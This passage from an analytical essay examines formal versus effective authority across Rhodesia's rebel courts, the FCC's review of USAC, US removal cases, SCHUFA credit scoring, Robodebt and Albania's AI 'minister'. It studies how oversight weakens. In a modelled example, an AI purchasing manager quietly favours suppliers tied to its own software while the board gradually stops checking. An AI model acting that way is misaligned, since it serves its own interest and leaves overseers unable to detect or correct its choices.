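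If officials are partly the people whose rulings others carry out, as this reply implies, then recognition by officials depends partly on who controls enforcement. The Privy Council had been Rhodesia's highest court, and it ceased to be part of the legal system once nobody in Salisbury would act on its orders. But the two tests are still distinct. In January 1968 the appeal court had no force of its own, yet a minister backed by an army replaced an order because the judges had found it invalid.

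### December 1979

Rhodesian officials followed the 1965 constitution and its successors for another eleven years. A guerrilla war spread through the countryside and weakened the general obedience that Hart's first condition requires. Sanctions and the cost of the war also weakened the economy. In 1979 the government, by then led by a black prime minister, Abel Muzorewa, agreed at talks in London to return the country to British control until new elections were held.

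On 11 December 1979 the parliament in Salisbury voted to end the country's independence. Lord Soames arrived the next day as British governor, with full power to make laws and run the administration. Officials could obey him without agreeing on where his authority came from. The vote changed nothing in English law, since Rhodesia had never stopped being a colony, but it gave Soames his authority under the rules that Salisbury's courts had applied since 1968.

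Soames brought only a small Commonwealth force to monitor the ceasefire, so he depended on the police, soldiers and civil servants who had served the rebel governments. They worked for him, even though their courts had declared eleven years earlier that Britain had no authority over them. He governed until Zimbabwe became independent in April 1980. John Fieldsend, who had been the first judge to resign, became the new country's first chief justice.

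## Review and removal in American agencies

When two governments gave Rhodesian officials conflicting orders, the officials' choice showed which government they served. Most administrations go for years without such a conflict. An agent proposes something, the principal approves it, and an outsider sees only a long series of approvals. In a recent case about a charge on telephone bills, American judges had to consider what such a series means.

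### How a private company calculates a public charge

Telephone companies have to pay into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for people on low incomes, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, and they can pass the cost on to their customers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, sets the rate they pay. In 1998 it appointed the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private non-profit corporation owned by an association of telephone companies, to run the fund. USAC bills the companies, distributes the money and prepares the figures the FCC uses to set the rate.

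The FCC divides the fund's projected expenses for the coming quarter by the companies' projected revenues for that quarter. In the Supreme Court's example in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the expenses equal 25% of the revenues, so a company that expects $100 million in revenue must pay $25 million.

USAC supplies both the revenue and expense figures. It only adds up the revenue forecasts that companies submit, but it has to estimate what the subsidy programmes will cost under the FCC's rules, which takes more work and leaves more room for error. It sends the FCC the expense figures at least 60 days before the quarter begins and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. The FCC can change these figures before it calculates and publishes the rate, and then has another 14 days to revise the published rate. If it does nothing, its rules treat the rate as "deemed approved", and the companies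 have to pay.

The fund paid out about $8.59 billion in 2024, up from $2.29 billion in 1998. Over roughly the same period the rate rose from less than 4% to nearly 37%, partly because the companies now earn less from the long-distance and international calls it applies to. If USAC overestimated expenses enough to raise the rate by one percentage point, the company in the Supreme Court's example would pay an extra $1 million a quarter.

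### The claim of rubber-stamping

In December 2021 the FCC proposed a rate of 25.2%. The non-profit Consumers' Research, a telephone company and several consumers used the 14 days to ask for a rate of zero. The FCC did not respond, so 25.2% took effect. The challengers then argued in court that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, and that the FCC had in turn given it to USAC.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the challengers in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that the court thought USAC had the final say over what the companies paid, because USAC's projections could take legal effect without formal approval. The judges objected to the combination of the two delegations and did not hold that either was unconstitutional by itself.

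The Supreme Court reversed this decision in June 2025 by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the FCC had kept all the decision-making power and took only "non-binding advice" from USAC. The FCC appoints USAC's directors and approves its budget. USAC may not make policy and must ask the FCC what an unclear rule means. Anyone who objects to a USAC action can have the FCC consider the matter afresh.

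Kagan also thought the challengers had misunderstood the 14-day period. Before it begins, the FCC has reviewed the projections, calculated the rate and published it. If the agency then stays silent, it only gives up a last chance to reconsider.

The challengers also argued that the FCC approved USAC's figures so automatically that its approval meant nothing. Kagan replied that it does not legally matter how often an agency revises a private body's recommendations, as long as they cannot take effect without the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given".

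This reply settles who has formal authority, but an FCC official who signed without opening the file would also satisfy it. Under European law on credit scoring, by contrast, it matters how heavily a decision-maker relies on someone else's score. A test of formal authority alone is more practical, however, because if courts had to measure how much attention officials paid, every agency that usually agreed with its advisers would have to defend its record, even if it agreed because the advisers were good.

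Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Congress must set a rate, or at least a cap, when it lets an agency decide how much tax to collect, so he did not say whether USAC was really in charge. But he pointed out that most of USAC's directors represent the industry or groups that benefit from the subsidies, such as schools and libraries. Since the companies can pass the charge on to their customers, they have little reason to resist an increase. These facts suggest why somebody should check USAC's estimates, though they do not show that USAC inflates them.

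### Limits on delegation to private bodies

The Supreme Court relied on two cases about coal. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, reasoning that businesses should not govern their competitors. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices to a government agency, which could accept, reject or change them. The majority thought USAC resembled the later boards. A private body may therefore calculate, draft and recommend, as long as a public body must approve the result.

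The Constitution may not contain even this limit. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the majority, added that nothing in the text seems to forbid delegation to private parties as such. *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation*, an article on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, suggested that a dispute over a horseracing authority would test the limit better because the FCC had such sweeping control over USAC. Three days after its telephone ruling, the Court sent the horseracing cases back to the lower courts to reconsider.

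In comments on the rate for the last quarter of 2025, Consumers' Research (2025) again asked for zero, but this time objected to USAC's work in collecting and spending the money. This objection bears more directly on effective authority. USAC would be only an adviser if it just forecast expenses, but it also sends the bills and pays the subsidies, which gives it some of the means of enforcement. It must follow the FCC's orders in this work too. To know who controls enforcement, we would have to see what happened if USAC refused an FCC order to stop a payment.

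Proposals to apply administrative law to AI systems face the same difficulty, because a law that requires human approval does not by itself require the approver to examine the decision.

### What a record without overrides can show

Kagan doubted that the ratio of approvals to rejections meant much, and the Supreme Court's opinion gives three possible reasons why the FCC seldom changes USAC's figures. The FCC may not be paying attention, as the challengers believed. It may object earlier, because USAC shares its projections informally before submitting them publicly, as some former commissioners told the Court. Or there may be little to dispute, because the FCC's rules define the programmes precisely.

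Congress seldom overturns what federal agencies do, and some scholars inferred that the agencies had escaped its control. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran replied in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) that Congress would look just as passive if it had complete control. An agency that knows what the relevant committee wants, and what the committee can do to its budget, will comply without an order, leaving the committee nothing to correct. Political scientists call this problem observational equivalence, which means that two different processes leave the same visible record.

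Weingast and Moran looked for times when the principal's wishes had changed. They studied the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and found that its choice of cases tended to follow the views of the senators who oversaw it. This is better evidence than a count of hearings, but a common cause, such as a shift in public opinion, could have moved both the senators and the commissioners.

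A very long record without overrides can be evidence of neglect if we know how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose USAC made a noticeable error in one quarter out of twenty, and a careful FCC would publicly correct every one. Such an FCC would have a 95% chance of correcting nothing in a single quarter, so one uneventful quarter is almost worthless as evidence of neglect. It would have about a 13% chance of correcting nothing in forty quarters, so ten years without a correction would be moderately good evidence that the FCC was not checking. But the calculation depends on an error rate that outsiders do not know, and it fails completely if the FCC corrects errors informally.

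### Planted errors and second calculations

A more direct method is to put a known error in front of the reviewer. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. The FCC's inspector general could arrange for USAC to submit an expense estimate with an extra $100 million in it and see whether anybody asked about it. The inspector general would need to withdraw the false figure before it affected the published rate, because otherwise customers would be charged for it.

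A few planted errors can be enough to test reviewers. If they catch half of all errors of a certain kind, the chance that they miss five in a row is one in 32, or about 3%, so five misses would be strong evidence that they catch fewer than half. The reviewers must not know they are being tested, and the planted errors must resemble the ones that matter. Someone who notices a misplaced decimal point may still overlook an estimate based on more generous eligibility rules than the FCC has adopted. The second error matters more for deciding who rules, because it would let USAC make policy through its estimates.

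Independent recalculation avoids the deception. A second team would get the same documents as USAC and produce its own estimate without seeing USAC's. If the two estimates agreed quarter after quarter, the FCC's habit of approving USAC's figures would look reasonable, though the FCC might still not have read them. If the estimates differed widely and the FCC had approved USAC's figures without comment, the claim of rubber-stamping would be much stronger. Adding up the companies' revenue forecasts again would take little work. Estimating the expenses again would take more, and an independent check would be most useful there.

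The informal exchanges between USAC and the FCC would also help test the former commissioners' account. Drafts that changed after FCC staff commented on them would support it, but unchanged drafts would be ambiguous, since USAC may have learned from earlier comments what the staff would accept.

These methods show whether the FCC knows enough to start an open conflict with USAC, but they cannot show that it would win. In the imagined tax office, an auditor could add false figures to a few hundred of the assessments awaiting the minister's signature and would probably learn within a week that the minister does not read them.

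### Why a principal may want to lose control

The economists Aghion and Tirole published a model in 1997 in which a sensible principal gives up much of its control on purpose. The principals discussed so far seemed to stop checking because they were negligent or overpowered.

Suppose a company's board has the right to decide every purchase, and an AI purchasing manager recommends suppliers. For each purchase, the board learns enough to choose a supplier itself with probability *E*, which depends on how hard it investigates. The manager learns enough to recommend one with probability *e*. An informed board makes its own choice. If only the manager is informed, the board accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, the company buys nothing. The board therefore decides with probability *E*, and the manager with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

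The board gains 1 from a choice of its own and 0.8 from one of the manager's, since the manager's preferences differ a little from the board's. Investigating costs the board *E*². Its net payoff is

*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)*e* − *E*²

To find the best level of effort, we take *e* as given and ask when a little more effort stops being worthwhile. Raising *E* slightly brings the board 1 more often, but it loses the 0.8*e* it could have expected from the manager, and the extra effort costs it 2*E*. The board should stop when 1 − 0.8*e* = 2*E*, which gives

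*E* = (1 − 0.8*e*)/2

| Chance that the manager is informed (*e*) | Board decides | Manager decides | Nobody decides | Board's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 35% | 35% | 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.81 |

As the manager improves, the board's share of the decisions falls from 30% to 10%, and its payoff rises from 0.49 to 0.81. The board could keep its 30% share by investigating as hard as before, but its payoff with a fully informed manager would then be only 0.77, so a board that cares about results will prefer to decide less often.

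The board's investigations also become less valuable when the manager is fully informed. If the board never investigated, it would receive 0.4 from the weaker manager and 0.8 from the fully informed one, so its own effort adds 0.09 in the first case and only 0.01 in the second. A director who proposed abolishing the board's purchasing committee could then show that doing so would make little difference to the company.

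Throughout this change the board keeps the final say, because it can reject any recommendation once it is informed. It does lose effective authority, but it chooses to and can reverse that choice. The FCC may be in a similar position. If USAC estimates expenses well and the rules leave it little discretion, commissioners who spent their time checking its calculations would be neglecting more important work.

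### What the model leaves out

The example holds *e* fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's full model, the agent also chooses how hard to work, and it works harder if it expects the principal to overrule it less often. A principal may therefore check less, or even give up its formal authority, to encourage a capable subordinate. This is a good reason to leave a human manager alone. It is less clear that an AI system would search harder for suppliers if the board stopped interfering, so the simpler version may suit software better.

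The board also has to know that the manager's choices are worth 0.8. Suppose they are worth only 0.2, perhaps because the AI system favours suppliers whose products work well with its own software. A board that still believed they were worth 0.8 would go on investigating 10% of the time and letting the manager decide the rest, expecting a payoff of 0.81 but receiving 0.27. The split would be the same in both cases, so the board could not discover its mistake by counting decisions. It would have to compare the manager's choices with its own on the same purchases, which it has nearly stopped doing.

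The model also leaves out changes over time. The cost of investigating stays at *E*² however rarely the board does it, but people who stop checking suppliers forget how. If the cost doubled to 2*E*², the board would decide 5% of purchases and the manager 95%. The board's payoff would hardly change, at just over 0.80, so the board wouldn't notice any harm. The damage would appear only if the board switched the manager off and worked alone, because it could then earn only 0.125, compared with 0.25 with its old skills. A series of sensible decisions to check less can therefore make a delegation irreversible in practice without anyone noticing.

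Finally, the model assumes that an informed board always gets its way. That assumption could fail if a purchasing manager controlled the company's bank account.

### Slaughter and the power to dismiss

A principal who checks little of an agent's work may still keep control by threatening to dismiss the agent. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether the president can make that threat.

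The first concerned the Federal Trade Commission. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and under the 1914 law the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities but did not accuse them of any of those grounds for removal, and Slaughter sued.

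In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. The Federal Trade Commission writes binding rules, judges disputes and sues companies. Roberts classed all of this as executive, and concluded that the commission's members exercise the president's power and must be removable at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld for-cause removal protection for the same commission's members.

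Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the older decision to create agencies at some distance from party politics. She thought the Constitution left them to decide when that distance was useful.

Roberts argued that the commissioners had never been independent of politics, because protection from the president tended to make them more obedient to Congress. He cited a 2001 article in which Kagan, then a law professor, made the same point. Weingast and Moran's findings fit this argument well, since the agency they found following the senators who oversaw it was the Federal Trade Commission. Letting the president dismiss commissioners at will may therefore shift their obedience from Congress to the president more than it reduces their independence.

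### Cook and the central bank

The second case concerned the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of a housing agency accused one of them, Lisa Cook, of making false statements on mortgage documents before she joined the board. Trump announced her dismissal five days later. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

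In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office as a Federal Reserve governor while her lawsuit continued. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The vote was five to four, and the majority also found the governors' protection from removal without cause constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

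The Court did not define cause exactly. It required a substantial reason, and whether a reason is substantial depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out that this leaves room for Trump to try again.

Roberts distinguished the Federal Reserve from the trade commission mainly by its history. Presidents also lacked full control of its predecessors, the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. The distinction is weaker in practice than in law, because the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for banks, much as the trade commission does for other companies. The economic reason for protecting the central bank is easier to defend. A president facing an election may want lower interest rates than the economy can bear, and lenders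 who suspect he sets the rates will trust the currency less.

The Supreme Court also recognised that the power to dismiss governors can influence them even when nobody uses it. Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would know this when deciding how to vote. A century without dismissals could therefore mean that the governors were secure or that they had been careful not to provoke anyone, the same observational equivalence that affects review. Cook's case provides some of the missing evidence, because the president tried to remove a governor and a court stopped him.

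### Is a protected agent still an agent?

The president cannot direct a Federal Reserve governor and can dismiss her only for good cause, so she is hardly the president's agent. Congress has much more power over her because it can pass a law that changes the bank's objectives or abolishes the bank. Roberts noted that Congress could also make the governors removable at will. The Federal Reserve is still Congress's agent, as the East India Company remained Parliament's agent after it stopped answering to the emperor.

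Rewriting an agent's mandate gives more control over delegated authority than dismissing the officeholder. When Trump dismissed Slaughter, the commission kept all its powers, and the dismissal changed only who would use them. A statute can remove those powers, though it is a slow and clumsy way to control individual decisions. Congress could in theory reverse an interest rate by statute, but banks would have been lending at that rate for months before the bill passed.

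Congress passes Hobbes's test because it meets on a date set by the Constitution and can legislate without help from the agencies. But it usually needs the president's agreement, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Concurring in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Gorsuch described the result as a ratchet. A simple majority can delegate a power with the president's agreement, but Congress may need two-thirds to take it back from a president who wants to keep it.

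Now that the president controls the trade commission, he has a reason to veto any bill that would weaken it. He has less reason to protect a central bank he cannot control, and might willingly sign a bill to limit its powers. Congress may therefore find it easier to rewrite the mandates of officials the president cannot dismiss at will than of those he can. Although both are legally agents of Congress, it may in practice have more control over the protected officials.

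Congress can also control most agencies by withholding their money. The Federal Reserve sets its own budget and keeps operating if Congress does nothing, so Congress would have to change the law before it could restrain the bank this way.

Unlike the Federal Reserve, the earlier central banks had charters that expired after twenty years unless Congress renewed them. The First Bank closed in 1811 when Congress failed to renew its charter. Congress passed a bill to renew the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it in 1832, and the bank lost its national role. A veto today would instead keep the Federal Reserve in place if Congress voted to abolish it.

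The country suffered financially after both the First and Second Banks of the United States closed. According to the Supreme Court's account, severe financial instability persuaded Congress to charter the second bank five years after the first closed, and a series of banking panics followed in the decades after the second closed. Congress has shown that it can close a central bank, though it has had to create another each time. An official whom nobody can dismiss at will is still an agent if the legislature can rewrite the official's mandate and bear the consequences.

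## Credit scores and automated debt notices

A lender turned down a woman in Germany for a loan after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates people's creditworthiness. When she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it outlined its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

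Her complaint reached the EU's highest court, which had to determine who had made the decision. In the American case about telephone charges, the Supreme Court thought it enough that the FCC had to approve its contractor's figures. The European court instead looked at what lenders actually did with the score.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score can be such a decision.

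The regulation does not define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The Court thought the word was broad enough to cover calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also significantly affected the applicant, because the referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court concluded that calculating the score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

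SCHUFA's view, that it merely prepared a decision for the lender, would have left the applicant without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The ban on automated decisions would not have applied to the calculation either. Under the ruling, an agency may produce a score that lenders rely on this heavily only if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards allows it. Those safeguards must include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

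The Court found that the agency had effective authority over the loan, although the lender had the formal authority to grant it. The evidence covers only refusals, however. A low score nearly always led to a refusal, but the German court had not found that a high score guaranteed a loan. SCHUFA therefore had something close to a veto, while banks could still choose among the applicants who passed.

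The ruling also makes the legal status of a score depend on who receives it. Suppose one bank rejects every applicant who scores below a threshold, while another calls applicants with low scores and lends to many of them. The same score from SCHUFA is a decision when it goes to the first bank but only information when it goes to the second. A rejected customer cannot tell which kind of bank she dealt with.

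### Proving that the score mattered

The German consumer federation vzbv pointed out that nobody had yet defined decisive influence in general terms, and courts have applied the test differently. Austria's data protection authority found in September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had used fully automated scoring unlawfully, as PPC Land reported. Austria's supreme administrative court, the VwGH (2026), considers the effect significant enough if the score plays a decisive role in a decision by someone else, such as a company that receives the credit report.

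The OLG Bamberg, a Bavarian appeal court, set a much stricter test in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). The automated decision had to take legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. Creating a score or passing it on was not enough. This is hard to reconcile with the European ruling, which concerned a score that a lender had received and acted on. A lender could avoid the ban by having an employee confirm each refusal, unless courts checked whether the employee had really considered it.

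On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for consumers to prove that a credit score was decisive in an unfavourable decision. Previously, a rejected customer would have needed to know what had happened inside the bank. Consumers now have to show only that a company received their score and made the decision at around the same time, and the court then presumes that the score was decisive (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026). In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this presumption the lightning-and-thunder rule.

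A loan refusal soon after a low score is weak evidence that the score influenced the bank, which may have refused because the applicant has no job. The presumption of influence will therefore sometimes be wrong, but SCHUFA and the bank are in a much better position than the customer to correct it. The judges could decide who loses when nobody proves how closely the bank followed the score, so they did not need a way to measure it.

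The same judgments limited what consumers can learn in advance. A court in Dresden had required SCHUFA, in almost all circumstances, to reveal how it weighted its criteria. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden rulings in four cases and sent the cases back, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. People can now demand a detailed explanation only after a score has put them at a disadvantage. Hubrig objects that this turns a right to control one's data into a means of limiting damage afterwards. Her objection also applies to effective authority, because a faulty formula can affect many people before any of them is entitled to examine it.

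A new section of Germany's data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, is the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). People may demand human review if a score was decisive. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had complained that a draft of the section did not provide legal certainty, and criticised the draft's complete ban on using address data.

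Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed that it no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) opposed this. A compromise draft circulated among the member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the idea, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

### How averaging creates a debt

SCHUFA's scores at least went to a lender who could have ignored them. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government sent people demands for money that a computer had calculated by an unlawful method. The scheme used only data matching and division, not AI.

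Australia pays social security benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds earnings figures that employers report for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided those figures evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what people had told the benefits agency, Centrelink.

Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar above $100 that the recipient earns in that fortnight. (The real rates were more complicated.) A woman has no work for the first half of the year. She truthfully reports no income for 13 fortnights and receives $7,150, none of which she has to repay. Then she finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights.

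A woman's employer reports wages of $26,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and counts $1,000 as her income for every fortnight, including those when she had no job.

| Each fortnight without work | Using her actual income | Using averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
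| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $5,850. If the employer had given the correct starting date, the system would have spread the wages over the second half of the year and calculated no debt. Averaging also works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

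### Who had to explain the difference

The scheme required recipients to go online and explain any discrepancy. According to a passage from the later Royal Commission, which Self-Employed Australia reprinted, the system averaged the income if a recipient did not respond, did not explain the discrepancy, or agreed with the employer's figure. The woman in the example could therefore create her own debt by truthfully confirming that she had earned $26,000 that year.

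To avoid the debt, she had to prove when she had earned the money, possibly with payslips several years old. The government had no evidence of her income in any particular fortnight, so it did not know whether she had been overpaid. It still treated the debt as real until she supplied the missing evidence.

The scheme saved money by removing the official who would have investigated the discrepancy. The social-policy researcher Peter Whiteford recalls on Austaxpolicy that when he described the method in a 2017 article, he thought Centrelink could not possibly have used it. The degree of automation varied. BTW Media distinguishes a manual process that began in 2015, an online system from 2016, and later versions that involved more staff. But the underlying problem remained, because the government kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019.

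### What the government knew

When Justice Beach approved a settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), he wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from their later benefits, kept their tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that some people went without food or took their own lives.

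A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, found in July 2023 that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that the law required assessments to use actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that repeated the department's view that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned legal risks and said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

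These findings make it difficult to describe Robodebt as a system outside human control, since officials designed the calculation and a minister agreed to develop it. But Cabinet approved a proposal document that left out the scheme's most important feature. Ministers outside the department could hardly object to a method that nobody had told them about, a problem Weber would have recognised.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt. Each ruling applied to only one person, and the government kept using the method on everyone else. It changed its policy only after Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, took a test case to the Federal Court and lawyers prepared a class action. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, and in 2020 it decided to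 cancel all debts that relied on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The Federal Court approved a settlement of about $112 million in 2021, on top of the refunds. The Royal Commission later obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Many of the documents it published had never come out in the class action. With them, the claimants could argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation, and the court approved this in June 2026.

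### What a human reviewer can catch

European law treats human intervention as a basic safeguard, but whether it works depends on what the reviewer can see. An official who checked the $5,850 debt against the employer's report would have found no mistake, because the reported $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000. Only the payslips would have shown that the woman had no income while she received benefits. Similarly, a bank employee who reviews a refusal and sees only the SCHUFA score cannot tell whether SCHUFA has confused the applicant with somebody else.

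Appeals bring in new evidence, but only from people who appeal. If one in twenty of the 433,000 recipients had gone to the tribunal and it had cancelled every one of their debts, more than 411,000 people would still have had an unlawful debt. A record of successful appeals could even have reassured the government that its safeguards were working.

People's sense of control is also an unreliable guide. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports an experiment in which 1,201 people in Britain read three short descriptions of government work, one each about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, human officials did the work. In others, AI did it, and the text mentioned only advantages, such as greater efficiency. The rest described the AI's advantages but added a warning that the government would come to depend on it, that its decisions would be hard to challenge, or that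 nobody could see how it reached them. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on seven-point scales.

Reading about the benefits of AI raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense of lost control by about a third of a point, although the description contained no warning. With a warning about dependence, the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to 5.43, and the share of people above the middle of the scale rose from 45% to 82%. Of those who read any of the warnings, 66% to 71% wanted the government to use less AI.

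Reading that a system is hard to reverse would naturally make people feel less in control, so the result without that warning is more informative. In that case, trust and the sense of lost control rose together. A government could therefore see trust rise after automation and wrongly conclude that citizens felt they had as much say as before. But the participants had read about imaginary arrangements for perhaps a minute, so their answers are not evidence of who controls a real one. Robodebt's victims lost control over their money regardless of how they felt about it, and the scheme used no AI.

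### The two systems and the four tests

SCHUFA and Robodebt both had effective authority over individual decisions, though they differ on the other tests. A low SCHUFA score usually meant no loan, and under Robodebt an averaged income meant a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

SCHUFA has no enforcement powers. It sends a score to a lender, which can then decline to lend. Robodebt was linked to people's benefit payments and tax refunds, so the government could often collect alleged debts without going to court. Ministers still controlled this system and could have told the department to stop. The government kept paying benefits after it ended the scheme, so the delegation was easy to reverse, though much of the harm was harder to undo.

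Recognition is harder to judge. Bank employees are not officials, but they seem to have treated a low score much as a clerk treats a rule. In Australia, officials for years followed the department's method over the tribunal's view of the law. They were probably obeying their superiors, and there is no reason to think they would have defended the computer's figure if a minister had ordered them to ask for payslips.

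Neither SCHUFA's credit scoring nor Robodebt had the final say. A lender could grant a loan despite a poor score, and courts could rule on SCHUFA's conduct. The tribunal could cancel any debt based on averaged income that came before it. The final-say test correctly identifies who ruled, since courts and ministers eventually stopped Robodebt and forced SCHUFA to explain itself. But Robodebt took $751 million without ever having the final say, so the test doesn't measure how much an agent can do before it is overruled.

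Part of the difficulty is that a tribunal may make the final decision in a case without being able to change the method used in others. If the tribunal's first ruling against averaging had bound the department in every similar case, the right of appeal would have protected hundreds of thousands of people who never used it. An investigator applying the test therefore needs to ask whether anyone can overturn the rule behind the decisions, and how soon.

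Correction took years in both countries. The German applicant complained in October 2018, and the European ruling came just over five years later. By then, SCHUFA said it had deleted the score. PPC Land reports that the Wiesbaden administrative court, which had referred the case to the European court, later required a proper explanation of a consumer's score of 85.96%. Robodebt ran for more than four years after the government's own lawyers had doubted its legality. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford*, its report on six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, in March 2026.

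Australia now has to turn the Royal Commission's findings into rules for other automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. One was for the agency to record any circumstances that make it hard for a person to respond to its demands. Another was to consider a common legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear route to review and public access to the rules the computers apply. Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who saw the instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have worked out whom it would harm. Some of the people it harmed are still waiting for settlement payments. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the first individually assessed payments should arrive in mid-2028, thirteen years after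 the scheme began.

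## Albania's AI minister

The Robodebt system had no title or office, but it was used to take money from hundreds of thousands of people. In September 2025, by contrast, the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, called a chatbot a minister before it had any part in the work he wanted it to do. Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the title. The court refused a year later, mainly because it thought the decrees had given the chatbot no power.

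### The announcement and the decrees

Rama introduced Diella on 11 September at an assembly of his Socialist Party, where he was presenting the government for his fourth term. He described it as the first cabinet member who was not physically present but "virtually created by Artificial Intelligence", according to *Albania's Diella* (Imeri, 2025). Earlier that year the government had launched Diella, whose name means "sun", as an assistant on its online portal, e-Albania. Microsoft helped with the project, according to *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (Courthouse News, 2025).

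Diella's new field was public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods, services and building work. Contracts for roads and hospitals have caused many of Albania's corruption scandals, and several former ministers are in prison or on trial. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported Rama's claim that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He also promised to move decisions on tenders away from the ministries. This would have transferred a lot of authority, because whoever chooses between bidders decides which companies receive public money. ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI "Minister" to Fight Corruption* (2025) noted that he did not explain how far people would supervise the system.

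President Bajram Begaj's decrees gave Diella a more modest role than the announcement had. Decree no. 331 of 12 September appointed Rama prime minister and made him responsible for Diella. Decree no. 333 of 15 September appointed the Council of Ministers and included one sentence about Diella. The official list of ministers did not include Diella, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The document instead made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister.

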